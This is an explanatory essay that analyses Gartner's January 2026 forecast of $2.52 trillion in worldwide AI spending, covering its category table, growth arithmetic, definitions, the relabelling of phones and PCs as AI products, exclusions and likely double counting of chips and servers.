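# Gartner's forecast of $2.5 trillion in worldwide AI spending in 2026

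## What did Gartner forecast in January 2026?

Gartner is an American research and advisory company that forecasts worldwide spending on computers, software and related services. It also publishes a forecast for artificial intelligence alone, which it updates roughly every quarter. On 15 January, Gartner (2026) forecast that worldwide AI spending would reach $2.52 trillion in 2026, 44% more than in 2025. More than half of that was for AI infrastructure, meaning the chips, machines and rented computing capacity that AI runs on. Gartner (2026) raised the 2026 figure to about $2.60 trillion in May. The growth rate in EconoTimes' *Gartner Forecasts Global AI Spending Will Reach $4.05 Trillion in 2027* (2026) implies that Gartner raised it again in November, to about $2.75 trillion. All of these totals rest on Gartner's broad definition of AI spending.

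### The company and its press release

Gideon Gartner and David Stein founded Gartner in 1979 to sell research on the computer industry, at first mostly about IBM. Its shares now trade on the New York Stock Exchange. According to Gartner's *2025 Annual Report*, revenue that year was $6.5 billion, including $5.1 billion from subscriptions to its research and analysts, $645 million from conferences and $552 million from consulting.

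Gartner's subscribers, about 13,300 organisations at the end of 2025, include both buyers and sellers of technology. Gartner helps buyers choose AI tools and move them from trial to everyday use, and it advises sellers on which products to back and how to price them. Buyers provide more of its income. In its annual report for 2024, Gartner attributed a little under a quarter of its contract value, the annualised value of subscriptions in force, to technology vendors.

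On the February earnings call, Gartner's chief executive, Gene Hall, called AI "our highest demand topic" and said the firm had more than 200,000 in-depth conversations with clients about it in 2025 (S&P Global Market Intelligence, *Gartner, Inc. FQ4 2025 Earnings Call Transcripts*, 2026). Gartner therefore gains when AI looks both large and hard to navigate. That is a reason to compare the forecast with figures that Gartner did not produce, though it is not evidence that the forecast is wrong, since clients who budget around a bad number have a reason to cancel.

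The January press release is also partly an advertisement. Gartner describes itself in it as "the world authority on AI" and refers clients to a fuller report, *Forecast: AI Spending, Worldwide, 2024-2029, 4Q25*. The release itself provides a table with eight categories and some remarks from John-David Lovelock, a senior Gartner analyst, which are more cautious than the headline. Lovelock said that experienced organisations were putting proven outcomes ahead of speculative potential, and that AI would spend all of 2026 in the "Trough of Disillusionment", Gartner's name for the stage at which interest in a technology falls because early projects disappoint.

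### The table

Gartner publishes its figures in millions of dollars. This table shows them in billions, with the largest category first. The last two columns are calculations from Gartner's unrounded numbers.

| Category | 2025 ($bn) | 2026 ($bn) | 2027 ($bn) | Share of 2026 total | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI infrastructure | 965.0 | 1,366.4 | 1,748.2 | 54.1% | 41.6% |
| AI services | 439.4 | 588.6 | 761.0 | 23.3% | 34.0% |
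| AI software | 283.1 | 452.5 | 636.1 | 17.9% | 59.8% |
| AI cybersecurity | 25.9 | 51.3 | 86.0 | 2.0% | 98.1% |
| AI platforms for data science and machine learning | 21.9 | 31.1 | 44.5 | 1.2% | 42.3% |
| AI models | 14.4 | 26.4 | 43.4 | 1.0% | 83.0% |
| AI application development platforms | 6.6 | 8.4 | 10.9 | 0.3% | 27.8% |
| AI data | 0.8 | 3.1 | 6.4 | 0.1% | 277.1% |
| **Total** | **1,757.2** | **2,527.8** | **3,336.7** | **100%** | **43.9%** |

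Gartner's table lists spending in millions of dollars, so the 2026 infrastructure entry of 1,366,360 means $1.37 trillion. ITPro's *Companies continue to splash out on AI, despite disillusionment with the technology* gave infrastructure spending as $1.3 billion and services spending as $588.6 million, both about a thousand times too small.

Infrastructure, services and software together make up 95% of the total for 2026. The other five categories account for the remaining $120 billion. AI models, the trained systems that produce text, images or computer code, make up 1% of the total. Gartner expected about $52 of spending on infrastructure for every dollar spent in the models category.

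Gartner (2026) forecast in February that worldwide spending on all information technology would reach $6.15 trillion in 2026, up 10.8%. The AI total is about two fifths as large, but it can't be treated as a share of the IT total because the two forecasts sort products differently. For example, the IT forecast includes a little over $650 billion for all data centre systems, whether for AI or not, while the AI forecast includes twice that for AI infrastructure alone.

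### Where the 44% comes from

Gartner forecast that worldwide AI spending would rise from $1,757.2 billion in 2025 to $2,527.8 billion in 2026. That is an increase of $770.7 billion, or 43.9%, which Gartner rounds to 44%.

The text of the release gives the total as "$2.52 trillion" because Gartner cut off the remaining digits of $2,527.8 billion, which rounds to $2.53 trillion. It did the same in May, when $2,595.7 billion became "$2.59 trillion". The difference is about $8 billion, which is small beside the total but roughly as much as the whole category of AI application development platforms. A reader who tries to reproduce Gartner's growth rate from the $2.52 trillion figure will get 43%.

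Infrastructure accounts for $401.4 billion of the increase, or 52%. Software adds $169.3 billion, services $149.2 billion, and everything else about $51 billion. If infrastructure spending stayed at its 2025 level, total spending would grow by 21%.

Gartner put the heading "AI Infrastructure Drives AI Spending" on the release, which is right in dollars but wrong for growth rates. Infrastructure accounts for most of the increase in 2026 because it was already so large in 2025. In the January figures it grows by 41.6%, slightly slower than the total, while the other seven categories together grow by 46.6%. Its share of the total falls from 54.9% in 2025 to 54.1% in 2026 and 52.4% in 2027.

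Gartner forecast that total spending would grow by 32% in 2027, down from 44% in 2026. The increase in dollars would still be larger than the year before ($809 billion against $771 billion) because the starting point is so much higher. Gartner expected infrastructure spending to rise by $382 billion in 2027, somewhat less than in 2026, so its January forecast had the building boom continuing but no longer accelerating.

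### Servers and the companies that buy them

Gartner also forecast in the release that spending on AI-optimised servers would rise by 49% in 2026, "representing 17% of total AI spending".

A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network, such as storing files, delivering web pages or running a company's accounts. General-purpose processors suit most of that work, but an AI-optimised server is built around chips designed for AI calculations, most often graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first developed GPUs to draw images on screens, which takes a huge number of small calculations that can all run at once. Training and running AI models involves similar calculations, mostly multiplying and adding numbers in large grids.

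Seventeen per cent of $2,528 billion is about $430 billion, or anywhere from about $417 billion to $442 billion if the 17% is rounded to the nearest whole number. Gartner's wording is ambiguous, but the 17% must describe all spending on these servers rather than only the increase. A $430 billion increase in server spending would exceed the $401 billion increase in all infrastructure spending, which includes servers, so spending on other infrastructure would have to fall.

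If spending on AI-optimised servers grows 49% to $430 billion in 2026, it will have risen by about $141 billion from about $288 billion in 2025. These servers account for a little under a third of AI infrastructure spending in 2026 and about 35% of its growth. The remaining infrastructure spending, nearly $940 billion, includes rented computing capacity and devices with AI features.

Most of these servers go into data centres, large buildings that also hold their power supply and cooling. Some owners use the servers for their own products, and many also rent out computing power, storage and software over the internet, a service known as the cloud. Hyperscalers are the few companies that run the largest data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Gartner attributed the $401 billion rise in infrastructure spending to technology providers "building out AI foundations", meaning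 that companies that sell technology were equipping themselves to sell AI. What an ordinary business pays for an AI assistant is counted elsewhere in the table.

When a hyperscaler buys servers, it records the purchase as capital expenditure, which is money spent on assets that will last for years. It pays at once or nearly so, but spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the machines. Capital expenditure is easy to confuse with AI spending because news reports quote both in hundreds of billions of dollars, often in the same paragraph. A company's capital expenditure covers long-lived assets of every kind, including buildings and equipment with no connection to AI. Gartner adds up sales in the markets it classes as AI, and much of that spending, such as consulting fees and software subscriptions, is not capital expenditure for anyone.

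### Current dollars

All the figures in the table are in current dollars, which means they are not adjusted for inflation. A 44% rise in spending therefore doesn't mean a 44% rise in computing power, the number of servers or the use of AI. If a machine costs a fifth more than it did last year, buying the same number of them raises spending by a fifth. In the November edition, Gartner named "memflation", the rising price of computer memory, as one of two reasons why it expected spending on AI-optimised servers to keep climbing. Computing power can also grow faster than spending, since a newer chip may do far more calculations per dollar than the one it replaces.

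Exchange rates add a smaller distortion. A worldwide total in dollars includes sales made in euros or yen, and those same sales convert into more dollars when the dollar weakens. For example, Gartner's report for the second quarter of 2026 said its own revenue in the first half of the year fell 1% in reported dollars, but 3% with exchange rates held constant.

### A forecast compared with an estimate

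The figures in the 2026 column are forecasts. Gartner published them two weeks into the year, before most of the sales they cover had taken place, so they could not yet be checked in full against records. The 2027 figures are even further removed from recorded sales because they build on the 2026 forecast.

The 2025 figures in Gartner's January table were estimates, because many large technology companies had not yet reported their results for the last quarter of 2025 by 15 January. In May, Gartner raised the 2025 total by less than half a per cent, from $1,757.2 billion to $1,764.9 billion, which would have lowered the January growth rate only from 43.9% to 43.2%. Revisions of this size matter more for the small categories. The restatement of 2025 infrastructure alone, at $10.6 billion, was larger than Gartner's entire January forecast for AI application development platforms in 2026. The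 table gives figures to the nearest million dollars, but their last several digits are not reliable.

The forecast also depends on a small group of buyers. Gartner (2025) stated that the September 2025 edition assumed continued investment in AI infrastructure, with the major hyperscalers putting more money into data centres, AI hardware and GPUs. Infrastructure spending was also the source of most of the risk to the January total. If it had come in 10% below the forecast in 2026, the total would have been $137 billion lower, a difference larger than the five smallest categories combined, and growth would have been 36% instead of 44%.

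## What does Gartner count as AI spending?

Gartner's total covers things people buy in order to use AI, such as access to a language model, and ordinary products with AI built in. In the September 2025 edition, smartphones and PCs made up 27% of the total for 2026.

The January 2026 table doesn't show this because it has a single line for all infrastructure. In May, Gartner listed what that line contains: AI-optimised IaaS (computing capacity that customers rent from a cloud company), AI-optimised servers, AI network fabric, AI processing semiconductors and devices. *AI spend soars to unprecedented levels* (Gibson, 2026) quoted the same list from the September 2026 edition. The list gives no dollar figures for the parts, and The Next Platform's *Gartner Takes Another Stab At Forecasting AI Spending* criticised the January edition for giving less detail than the one before. That earlier table,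 published in September 2025, is the better guide to what the total includes. Its figures are below in billions of dollars, with the largest line first.

| Category | 2024 ($bn) | 2025 ($bn) | 2026 ($bn) | Share of 2026 total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GenAI smartphones | 244.7 | 298.2 | 393.3 | 19.4% |
| AI-optimised servers | 140.1 | 267.5 | 329.5 | 16.3% |
| AI services | 259.5 | 282.6 | 324.7 | 16.1% |
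| AI application software | 83.7 | 172.0 | 269.7 | 13.3% |
| AI processing semiconductors | 138.8 | 209.2 | 267.9 | 13.2% |
| AI infrastructure software | 56.9 | 126.2 | 229.8 | 11.4% |
| AI PCs | 51.0 | 90.4 | 144.4 | 7.1% |
| AI-optimised IaaS | 7.4 | 18.3 | 37.5 | 1.9% |
| GenAI models | 5.7 | 14.2 | 25.8 | 1.3% |
| **Total** | **987.9** | **1,478.6** | **2,022.6** | **100%** |

"GenAI" is short for generative AI, the kind behind chatbots and image generators. Smartphones are the largest line in the table, ahead of the servers in AI data centres. Gartner keeps its full market definitions in reports for paying clients, but its press releases define some categories and contain hints about others.

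### Servers, chips and rented capacity

If Meta buys a rack of GPU machines for a data centre, Gartner counts the purchase under AI-optimised servers. The September label adds "GPU and Non-GPU AI Accelerators", so servers built around other AI chips count too. The public summary of *Forecast Analysis* (O'Connell, 2025), the client report on this market, forecasts sales of 3.7 million of these servers for $461 billion in 2029. That is about $125,000 each, a price that covers the whole machine, including the memory and AI chips.

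AI processing semiconductors are chips "designed to execute" AI workloads, in data centres and in users' own devices, according to Gartner's wording as reported in EP&T Magazine's *Worldwide AI chips revenue to reach $53B* (2023). A phone maker's order for processors that can run AI would therefore count. Data centres used to account for a fairly small share, with server accelerators making up $21 billion of the $71 billion that Gartner (2024) forecast for AI chips in 2024. Most of these chips end up inside other items in the table, which raises the question of whether Gartner counts them twice.

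Gartner (2025) defined AI-optimised infrastructure as a service (IaaS) as spending on high-performance computing resources, such as GPUs, "designed for large-scale AI processing". This includes, for example, a bank renting GPUs by the hour to run a fraud-detection model. In August, Gartner (2026) estimated the market at $42 billion for 2026, about 15% of all spending on rented computing infrastructure that year. It expected $23.3 billion of that to go to inference, which means running models that are already trained, and $19 billion to go to training.

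Network fabric is the equipment that connects the chips in a data centre so that thousands of them can work on one model. An example would be a cloud company's order for high-speed switches. The September 2025 table has no line for network fabric, and Gartner names the category in its press releases without defining it.

### Phones and PCs

Gartner (2025) defines a GenAI smartphone as one with a built-in neural engine or neural processing unit (NPU) that can run small language models. An NPU is hardware designed for AI calculations, and a small language model is compact enough to run on the phone without a data centre. The category includes premium phones and "basic" ones costing less than $350. It excludes only the simplest phones, which Gartner calls utility smartphones.

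Gartner (2024) defined an AI PC as a PC with a neural processing unit (NPU). That includes Windows machines with x86 or Arm processors and Apple's Arm-based Macs. Both definitions depend on what the machine can do, so a new MacBook used for email and spreadsheets counts as an AI PC.

Gartner also counts the whole price of the device, including the screen, battery and camera. It forecast that people would spend $393.3 billion on 559 million GenAI smartphones in 2026, or $704 a phone. Its figures for AI PC spending and shipments work out at about $1,009 a machine.

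### Software, models and services

Gartner's releases don't define AI application software or AI infrastructure software, or explain how much AI a program needs to qualify as either. Application software would include an office assistant such as Microsoft's Copilot, which drafts emails and summarises documents. Infrastructure software is the layer that other programs run on, and would include a database with AI search built in. The January table merges the two categories into one AI software line and has separate lines for several smaller markets.

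The AI models category is the narrowest of these, and perhaps the closest to what a general reader means by AI spending. It includes, for example, what a software company pays an AI developer for access to a language model. In a later forecast, in July, Gartner (2026) divided this market into $23.4 billion for foundation models, which are general-purpose, and $4.9 billion for models specialised in a field or task. It forecast another $26.4 billion for data science and machine learning platforms, where a retailer's analysts might build a model to predict demand, and $9.5 billion for application development platforms, where its programmers might build a customer-service chatbot.

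AI cybersecurity has no public definition. The Next Platform took it to mean tools, often AI-based, for securing AI systems. Software that stops employees from pasting customer records into a chatbot would fit. Lovelock attributed growth in the AI data market to synthetic data, according to Computer Weekly's *Gartner: AI and datacentre spending ramps up*. For example, a medical software firm might buy artificial patient records to train a model without exposing real patients' data. In November Gartner added a line for AI agents and assistants, at $30 billion for 2026, according to IT之家's *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026).

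AI services is a far larger category, but also one of the vaguest. The closest thing to a public definition is a November quote from Lovelock, published by Gartner, that services vendors help with "strategy, data preparation, integration and ongoing deployment". For example, an insurer that pays a consultancy to connect a language model to its claims records is buying AI services.

It isn't clear where Gartner counts the fees that businesses pay each time their software calls a model. The Next Platform's *Dicing, Slicing, And Augmenting Gartner's AI Spending Forecast* guessed that they were in AI services, along with consulting and technical support. But Gartner's July release on models and platforms discusses usage-based pricing, which suggests that at least some of these fees are in the models line. Comparing that line with the revenue of OpenAI or Anthropic would require knowing which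 fees it includes.

### Relabelling

If a company replaces 1,000 laptops that have no NPU with 1,000 that do, at the same price of $1,000 each, it spends no more than it did last time, but Gartner's AI total now includes an extra $1 million. This relabelling happens when a product gains an AI feature and its sales move into the AI total, even if the buyer pays nothing extra.

One way to look for relabelling is to compare the growth in spending on AI products with the growth of the whole market they belong to. If spending on AI devices rises by more than spending on all devices, spending on other devices must be falling by the difference. The table below compares the AI figures from the September and January editions with the whole-market figures from Gartner's forecasts for all information technology, published in July 2025, October 2025 and February 2026.

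| Market and year | Forecasts compared | Rise in AI products ($bn) | Rise in whole market ($bn) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Devices, 2025 | September and July 2025 | 93 | 39 |
| Devices, 2026 | September and October 2025 | 149 | 53 |
| Software, 2025 | September and July 2025 | 158 | 118 |
| Software, 2026 | September and October 2025 | 201 | 189 |
| Software, 2026 | January and February 2026 | 169 | 184 |

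The comparisons are rough because Gartner sorts products differently in the two forecasts, and the October figures come from a later quarter than the September ones. For devices, though, the gap is too wide for the different sorting to explain. Gartner expected spending on AI phones and PCs to rise by $149 billion in 2026, but spending on all devices to rise by only $53 billion. About $96 billion of the AI increase, nearly two thirds, therefore replaces spending on devices without AI features.

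PC unit sales show the same pattern. Gartner (2025) forecast in August that sales of AI PCs would grow from 78 million in 2025, or 31% of the market, to 143 million in 2026, or 55%. At those shares, sales of all PCs would grow from about 251 million to 262 million. AI PC sales would therefore rise by 65 million, while total PC sales would rise by about 11 million.

Gartner appears to count the full price of a GenAI smartphone as AI spending. Spending per phone falls from about $940 in 2024 to $807 in 2025 and $704 in 2026, as cheaper models with NPUs join the expensive ones. Gartner expected unit sales of these phones to rise 51% in 2026 and spending on them to rise 32%.

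Some of the device spending is new. In October 2025 Gartner estimated that the availability of AI devices had added more than $30 billion to overall spending that year, about a third of the $93 billion rise in its AI device figures. Lovelock also told CRN, in *IT spending to soar almost ten per cent this year*, that PCs and phones were becoming more expensive "to get them AI ready". By 2026 prices were rising for a different reason. In February, Gartner (2026) warned that the soaring cost of memory would hit the PC market hardest. If more expensive memory adds $50 to the price of a laptop with an NPU, that $50 is counted in the AI total too.

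Software is harder to judge. The growth in AI software that Gartner forecast in January equals 92% of the growth it forecast for all software in February. That would leave the rest of the software market growing by just $15 billion, or 1.5%. Gartner also counts generative AI models as software, and including their growth leaves almost none for software without AI.

That pattern would appear if Gartner were moving existing products into the AI category, but also if customers were paying more for AI features, and there is good evidence that they are. In October 2025 Lovelock said that generative AI features were now everywhere in software that businesses already owned, and that "these features cost more money". His example for CRN was Salesforce, which includes its Einstein AI product in the price of its software, so customers spend a little more and get a little more. Gartner (2024) expected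 email and authoring software, an old market with few suppliers, to add $7.4 billion of spending in 2025, partly because of generative AI.

Gartner's total depends heavily on whether it counts the full price of a product with AI features or only the extra charge for them, and its public releases don't make clear which it does. If a supplier adds an AI assistant to a $100 subscription and raises the price to $110, Gartner could count either $10 or the full $110 as AI spending. The Next Platform read the January edition as putting products into "the AI bucket" once they have AI functions, even minor ones, and recalled that the markets for cloud computing and server virtualisation once "grew" in the same way. Gartner's figures also suggest that it counts full prices. Spending on AI application and infrastructure software together rises by $359 billion, from $141 billion in 2024 to $500 billion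 in 2026. It is hard to see how surcharges for AI features could account for that increase when spending on all software was rising by roughly $320 billion.

### The generative AI forecast of March 2025

Relabelling had an even larger effect on an earlier forecast. In March 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that worldwide spending on generative AI alone would reach $644 billion that year, up 76.4%. This included $398 billion for devices, $181 billion for servers, $37 billion for software and $28 billion for services. Gartner wrote that 80% of the spending would go to hardware, but devices and servers make up 90% in its table.

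Spending on generative AI devices grew by 845.5% in 2024, from about $21 billion to $200 billion. Spending on devices of all kinds grew by 6% that year, or a little over $40 billion, according to the IT forecast Gartner (2025) published in January. So most of the increase in generative AI devices must have come from new device models replacing old ones in the normal course of business.

Prickett Morgan (2025), in *Picking Apart An Ebullient GenAI Spending Forecast*, argued in the trade publication IT Jungle that the forecast looked rosier than it should because companies were putting AI hardware into PCs that "most consumers do not actively want". Removing devices lowered the total for 2025 to $245.5 billion and its growth to 48.5%. He at first called the whole device line "AI PCs", but phones account for more than three quarters of AI device spending in 2025 in the September table, so his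 objection applies mainly to phones.

Gartner agreed with him on the facts. Lovelock said in the March release that consumers were "not chasing these features" and would be "forced to purchase them" as manufacturers made AI standard. In January, SiliconANGLE's *Gartner sees 10% IT spending jump in 2025* (2025) quoted Lovelock as saying of AI in PCs that "there's really no software that takes advantage of that functionality". People were buying new PCs because the ones from the pandemic were due for replacement and Microsoft was about to end support for Windows 10. Gartner had written in 2024 that businesses were unlikely to pay a premium for AI features, and would buy AI PCs to be ready for the future and because there would be few alternatives.

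The argument for including these devices is that their hardware can run AI. By August 2025 Gartner was describing small language models that run directly on a PC, which lets them respond faster, rely less on cloud services and keep the user's data on the machine. It expected that by the end of 2026, 40% of software vendors would make AI features that run on the PC an investment priority, up from 2% in 2024. A developer deciding whether to write such a feature needs to know how many PCs could run it, regardless of why people bought them. Gartner doesn't consider buyers' motives elsewhere in the table either, and it counts an AI-optimised server in full even if the server is idle for half the year.

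So the device figures are a reasonable measure of how much AI-capable equipment people are buying, but they poorly reflect how much people want AI. Without phones and PCs, the September total for 2026 drops from $2.02 trillion to $1.48 trillion. Its growth barely changes, from 36.8% to 36.2%, because by then the other categories were growing almost as fast. The January edition also includes devices, but Gartner did not publish their amount. If it were still $538 billion, as in the September edition, devices would make up 21% of the $2.53 trillion total.

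### What the total leaves out

In its September table, Gartner expected companies to spend $330 billion on AI-optimised servers in 2026, but expected cloud companies to take in only $37.5 billion from renting out AI capacity. The Next Platform had noticed that the rental figure for 2024 was low and asked Lovelock about it.

Lovelock explained that the IaaS line contains only the revenue that hyperscalers book from selling capacity to customers. A company's use of its own servers isn't counted, because no sale takes place. For instance, Microsoft runs Copilot on its own server farms, and its Copilot revenue "shows up in the email and authoring forecast, not in the IaaS forecast". Gartner does not try to track internal use or transfers between departments. Lovelock said the hyperscalers were building their huge data centres mainly to sell their own AI products, not to rent out the machines.

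In the Copilot example, Gartner counts Microsoft's purchase of the servers and the customer's subscription to the software. It doesn't count a notional rent that the Copilot team might owe the team running the data centre. This seems right for a forecast of sales, but it makes the IaaS line a poor measure of how much computing AI uses. Lovelock's answer also leaves part of the question open, because The Next Platform had pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their computing capacity from outside cloud companies, and those are real sales between separate firms.

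The total also excludes free use of AI, for the same reason. A person who asks a free chatbot for a recipe pays nothing, so the total doesn't change. Lovelock told CRN that he expected free versions of AI tools to bring "more users, but not more money".

Gartner has not published a list of exclusions, so its treatment of buildings, electricity, staff pay and investment has to be inferred from what it says it measures. Its September table is titled "AI Spending in IT Markets". Gartner says its wider IT forecast uses sales data from more than 1,000 vendors of hardware, software, IT services and telecommunications, and its March release on generative AI describes nearly the same method.

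Land and buildings are not IT products and don't fit any category in any edition of the forecast. If Amazon pays a construction firm to build a data centre, Gartner's total almost certainly excludes that payment but includes the servers installed there. The total also excludes electricity that a data centre's owner buys from a power company. Some construction and electricity costs are counted indirectly, because cloud companies have to recover them in the price they charge for rented capacity. Cooling equipment might count when it comes as part of a server and probably doesn't when it is part of the building, but the public definitions don't specify this.

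Gartner's total excludes the salaries a bank pays its own machine-learning engineers, because they are not sales by a technology vendor. If the bank hires the same engineers through a consulting firm, the firm's fee counts as AI services. Two banks doing identical work could therefore add very different amounts to the total. The salaries of an AI company's research staff may be a large part of the cost of a new model, but they are included only indirectly, through what customers later pay.

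Gartner's total also excludes investment in AI companies. The table has no line for it, and in September 2025 Lovelock said that venture capital was "providing additional tailwinds for AI spending", which treats it as a cause of spending rather than part of it. If an investor puts $1 billion into an AI start-up, the total does not change until the start-up spends the money, so buying $600 million of servers would raise it by $600 million.

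## Does the total count the same dollar more than once?

The total almost certainly counts some dollars more than once, because Gartner adds up the sales of companies that supply one another. The price of an AI chip enters the total when a server maker buys the chip and again when a cloud company buys the finished server. In the September 2025 edition, chips account for $268 billion of the $2,023 billion forecast for 2026, and most of that money probably appears again in another line. A total of this kind can be useful, but dividing it by another figure gives misleading results.

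### Gross sales and value added

Suppose a chip company sells $60,000 of chips to a server maker, which builds them into a server and sells it to a cloud company for $100,000. The cloud company rents the server's capacity to a software firm for $150,000. The software firm uses that capacity to run an AI assistant and sells $200,000 of subscriptions to a business. For simplicity, assume that these firms buy nothing else and that the server wears out within a year.

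| Sale | Gartner's category | Sales ($) | Paid to other firms ($) | Value added ($) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chips | AI processing semiconductors | 60,000 | 0 | 60,000 |
| Server | AI-optimised servers | 100,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Rented capacity | AI-optimised IaaS | 150,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Software | AI application software | 200,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 |
| **Total** | | **510,000** | **310,000** | **200,000** |

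Gross sales, meaning everything the four firms charged, come to $510,000. Value added is a firm's sales minus what it paid other firms for inputs. Across the chain it totals $200,000, the same amount the business paid at the end. The $310,000 difference is what the firms paid each other. The $60,000 for the chips is part of all four prices, so gross sales count it four times.

Gross sales also depend on how many firms share the work. If the cloud company wrote the AI assistant itself, there would be no rental to record, and gross sales would fall to $360,000 even though the business would pay the same price for the same software. Gross sales also magnify price increases. If the chips cost $10,000 more and every firm passes on exactly that amount, the business pays 5% more, but gross sales rise by $40,000, or 8%.

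### What Lovelock told The Next Platform

Gartner's September table has a line for each of the four sales, so the total could count the same dollar more than once if Gartner doesn't subtract the payments between firms before adding the lines up.

The Next Platform asked Lovelock a version of this question in September 2025. It didn't know what "AI Processing Semiconductors" covered, and suggested the line might include chips that hyperscalers and model developers order directly from chip designers for their own machines. Lovelock answered that Gartner's total was "a spending forecast, not a value-add projection", and that it represented the money that semiconductor companies and server sellers would each make in a year.

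The Next Platform took this to mean that chips and servers don't overlap. It reasoned that a forecast can't count a GPU twice if it measures either end-user sales (what the final buyers pay) or factory revenues (what manufacturers take in, before any distributor adds a margin). That is right for end-user sales, because the final buyer of a server pays for it once. But a forecast of factory revenues does count the GPU twice if it includes both chipmakers and server makers. Nvidia's revenue includes the price of a GPU, and so does Dell's when it sells a server with that GPU inside.

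Lovelock's answer fits the factory case better. He said that Gartner's forecast wasn't a value-added projection, which is the kind that would subtract the cost of chips from server sales. But he was briefly answering a slightly different question, and sales figures are better evidence than a close reading of two sentences.

### Testing the answer against sales figures

If Gartner's chip and server lines don't overlap, either the chip line excludes the chips inside the servers that Gartner counts, or the server line excludes the value of those chips.

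The chip line appears to include all AI processors, even those that end up in servers. In January, Gartner (2026) reported that chip companies' revenue from AI processing semiconductors had exceeded $200 billion in 2025. The September table lists $209 billion for that year under the same name. If Gartner had left out chips that end up in servers, its figure would be far smaller than the industry's total revenue.

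Gartner's older work on AI chips also suggests that the total counts some dollars more than once. Its 2024 forecast of AI chip revenue included $7.1 billion from chips for cars and $1.8 billion from chips for consumer electronics. Drivers don't buy the AI chip in a car separately, so these must be sales to manufacturers. In *Forecast Analysis: AI Semiconductors, Worldwide*, Gartner's Alan Priestley (2024) expected PCs and smartphones to drive much of the longer-term growth in chip revenue, and Gartner also counts those devices in the AI total.

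The remaining possibility is that the server line excludes the chips inside the servers. The full cost of AI servers in 2025 would then be close to the sum of the two lines, $477 billion. But in its July forecast for information technology, Gartner (2026) put 2025 worldwide spending on all data centre systems at $506 billion. That would leave about $29 billion for the ordinary servers, storage and network equipment also included in that figure.

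A narrower comparison gives an impossible result, with AI servers and AI chips together coming to $90 billion more than Gartner's figure for 2025 spending on all servers. That figure was $386.5 billion, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $9.76T IT spending forecast* (2026), which draws on the dataset behind Gartner's IT forecast.

Some of the chips went into phones, PCs and cars, so the comparison isn't quite fair. But Gartner credits Nvidia alone with $125.7 billion of semiconductor revenue in 2025, and most of Nvidia's business is in data centres. Adding that revenue to the AI server line gives $393 billion, which exceeds spending on all servers even before counting AI chips from AMD or Broadcom, or any servers without AI chips. The figures come from different editions, but using Gartner's January release would make the sum larger, because it implied a higher figure for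 AI servers in 2025, about $288 billion.

The 2026 figures allow a test using two server numbers from the same quarter. Gartner put spending on AI-optimised servers at $527.6 billion in its November edition, and Software Strategies Blog gives $722.4 billion for all servers. If the AI server figure excluded chips, the difference of $195 billion would have to pay for all ordinary servers, which cost around $100 billion in total in 2025, and for all the AI chips in new data centre machines worldwide. In September 2025, Gartner was already forecasting $268 billion of AI chip sales for 2026.

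Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner's $5.95 trillion AI forecast* (2026) describes a note that Gartner sent to clients in July. According to the blog, the note presents the forecast as a view across the whole AI value chain, so Gartner counts both the chip and the server it ships in. The blog is paraphrasing the note, and the part about chips and servers may be the blogger's own inference, but it agrees with the sales figures.

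The 2024 figures fit less well. Gartner's September table lists $138.8 billion for chips and $140.1 billion for servers that year. AI chips can't make up 99% of the price of servers, because that price also covers memory, power supplies and the server maker's profit, so a good part of the chips must have gone elsewhere. Some went into phones and PCs, and some probably sat in warehouses or in servers that weren't sold until 2025. Hyperscalers may also have bought chips directly and had them built into machines that Gartner doesn't record as server sales, which is the case The Next Platform had in mind.

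The evidence strongly suggests that Gartner counts chips and servers in full, but it doesn't show that every chip is counted again in another line. This matters to anyone who adds the lines together. The Next Platform added chips, servers and rented capacity to get $495 billion of AI data centre hardware in 2025, on the stated assumption that most of the chips belonged in that category. If all those chips were already inside the servers, the total would be about $286 billion.

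### Rented capacity and software

The next overlap, between spending on servers and spending on rented capacity, is small. Gartner's September forecast for AI-optimised IaaS in 2026 is $37.5 billion, so removing all of it would lower the total by less than 2%. The amount is small because the companies providing AI capacity use most of it themselves, as Lovelock told the trade publication CIO Dive.

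Much of the overlap is therefore between servers and software, as with Microsoft's Copilot servers and the subscriptions that are meant to pay for them. There is also overlap when a software firm pays for access to a model and builds it into a product, because the firm's payment belongs in the AI models category and its customers' payments belong in AI software. Gartner publishes nothing that shows how large these overlaps are.

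Timing makes the double counting harder to measure. A server lasts for several years, but Gartner counts its full price in the year of purchase. Customers pay for the software that runs on it over the following years, so some of the software revenue in the 2026 total covers the cost of servers counted in the 2024 total. Adding up Gartner's annual totals over a decade would therefore count the cost of a server twice. There is less double counting within any single year, especially when spending on servers is rising as fast as it is now.

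### How much smaller could the total be?

Only the September 2025 edition has enough public detail to try removing the overlaps. These are its totals in billions of dollars, with and without the lines in question.

| Total | 2025 ($bn) | 2026 ($bn) | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All nine lines | 1,478.6 | 2,022.6 | 36.8% |
| Without chips | 1,269.4 | 1,754.7 | 38.2% |
| Without chips, phones and PCs | 880.8 | 1,217.0 | 38.2% |

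With each chip counted once, the total for 2026 lies somewhere between $1,755 billion and $2,023 billion. The lower figure leaves out the whole chip line, which would be right only if every chip were also inside something else that Gartner counts. Chips in cars aren't, because the table has no line for cars, so Gartner counted them only once. The total is probably still nearer the lower figure, because so many of the chips go into servers.

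Removing phones and PCs narrows the market being measured, whereas the other changes correct double counting. Only the chips inside a phone are counted twice, and the phone is left out because people mostly buy phones for purposes other than AI. The resulting figure of $1,217 billion is a little too low even for this narrower market, because the calculation also subtracts the chips inside the phones, which are no longer counted twice once the phones are removed. Spending outside phones and PCs would be between $1,217 billion and $1,485 billion.

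Both lower figures still include the overlaps between servers, rented capacity and software. They are lower bounds only with respect to the double counting of chips, so a total that counted every dollar once could be smaller.

Double counting makes AI spending look larger than it is, but it had little effect on how fast Gartner expected spending to grow in 2026, because chip spending was growing at roughly the same pace as everything else.

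By the January edition, Gartner had merged chips into AI infrastructure. The overlap remained, because Gartner still listed both chips and servers in that category in May. Repeating the calculation for January therefore requires a substitute for the separate chip figure. In April, Gartner (2026) forecast semiconductor revenue of $1,320 billion for 2026 and expected AI semiconductors to make up about 30% of it, or roughly $396 billion.

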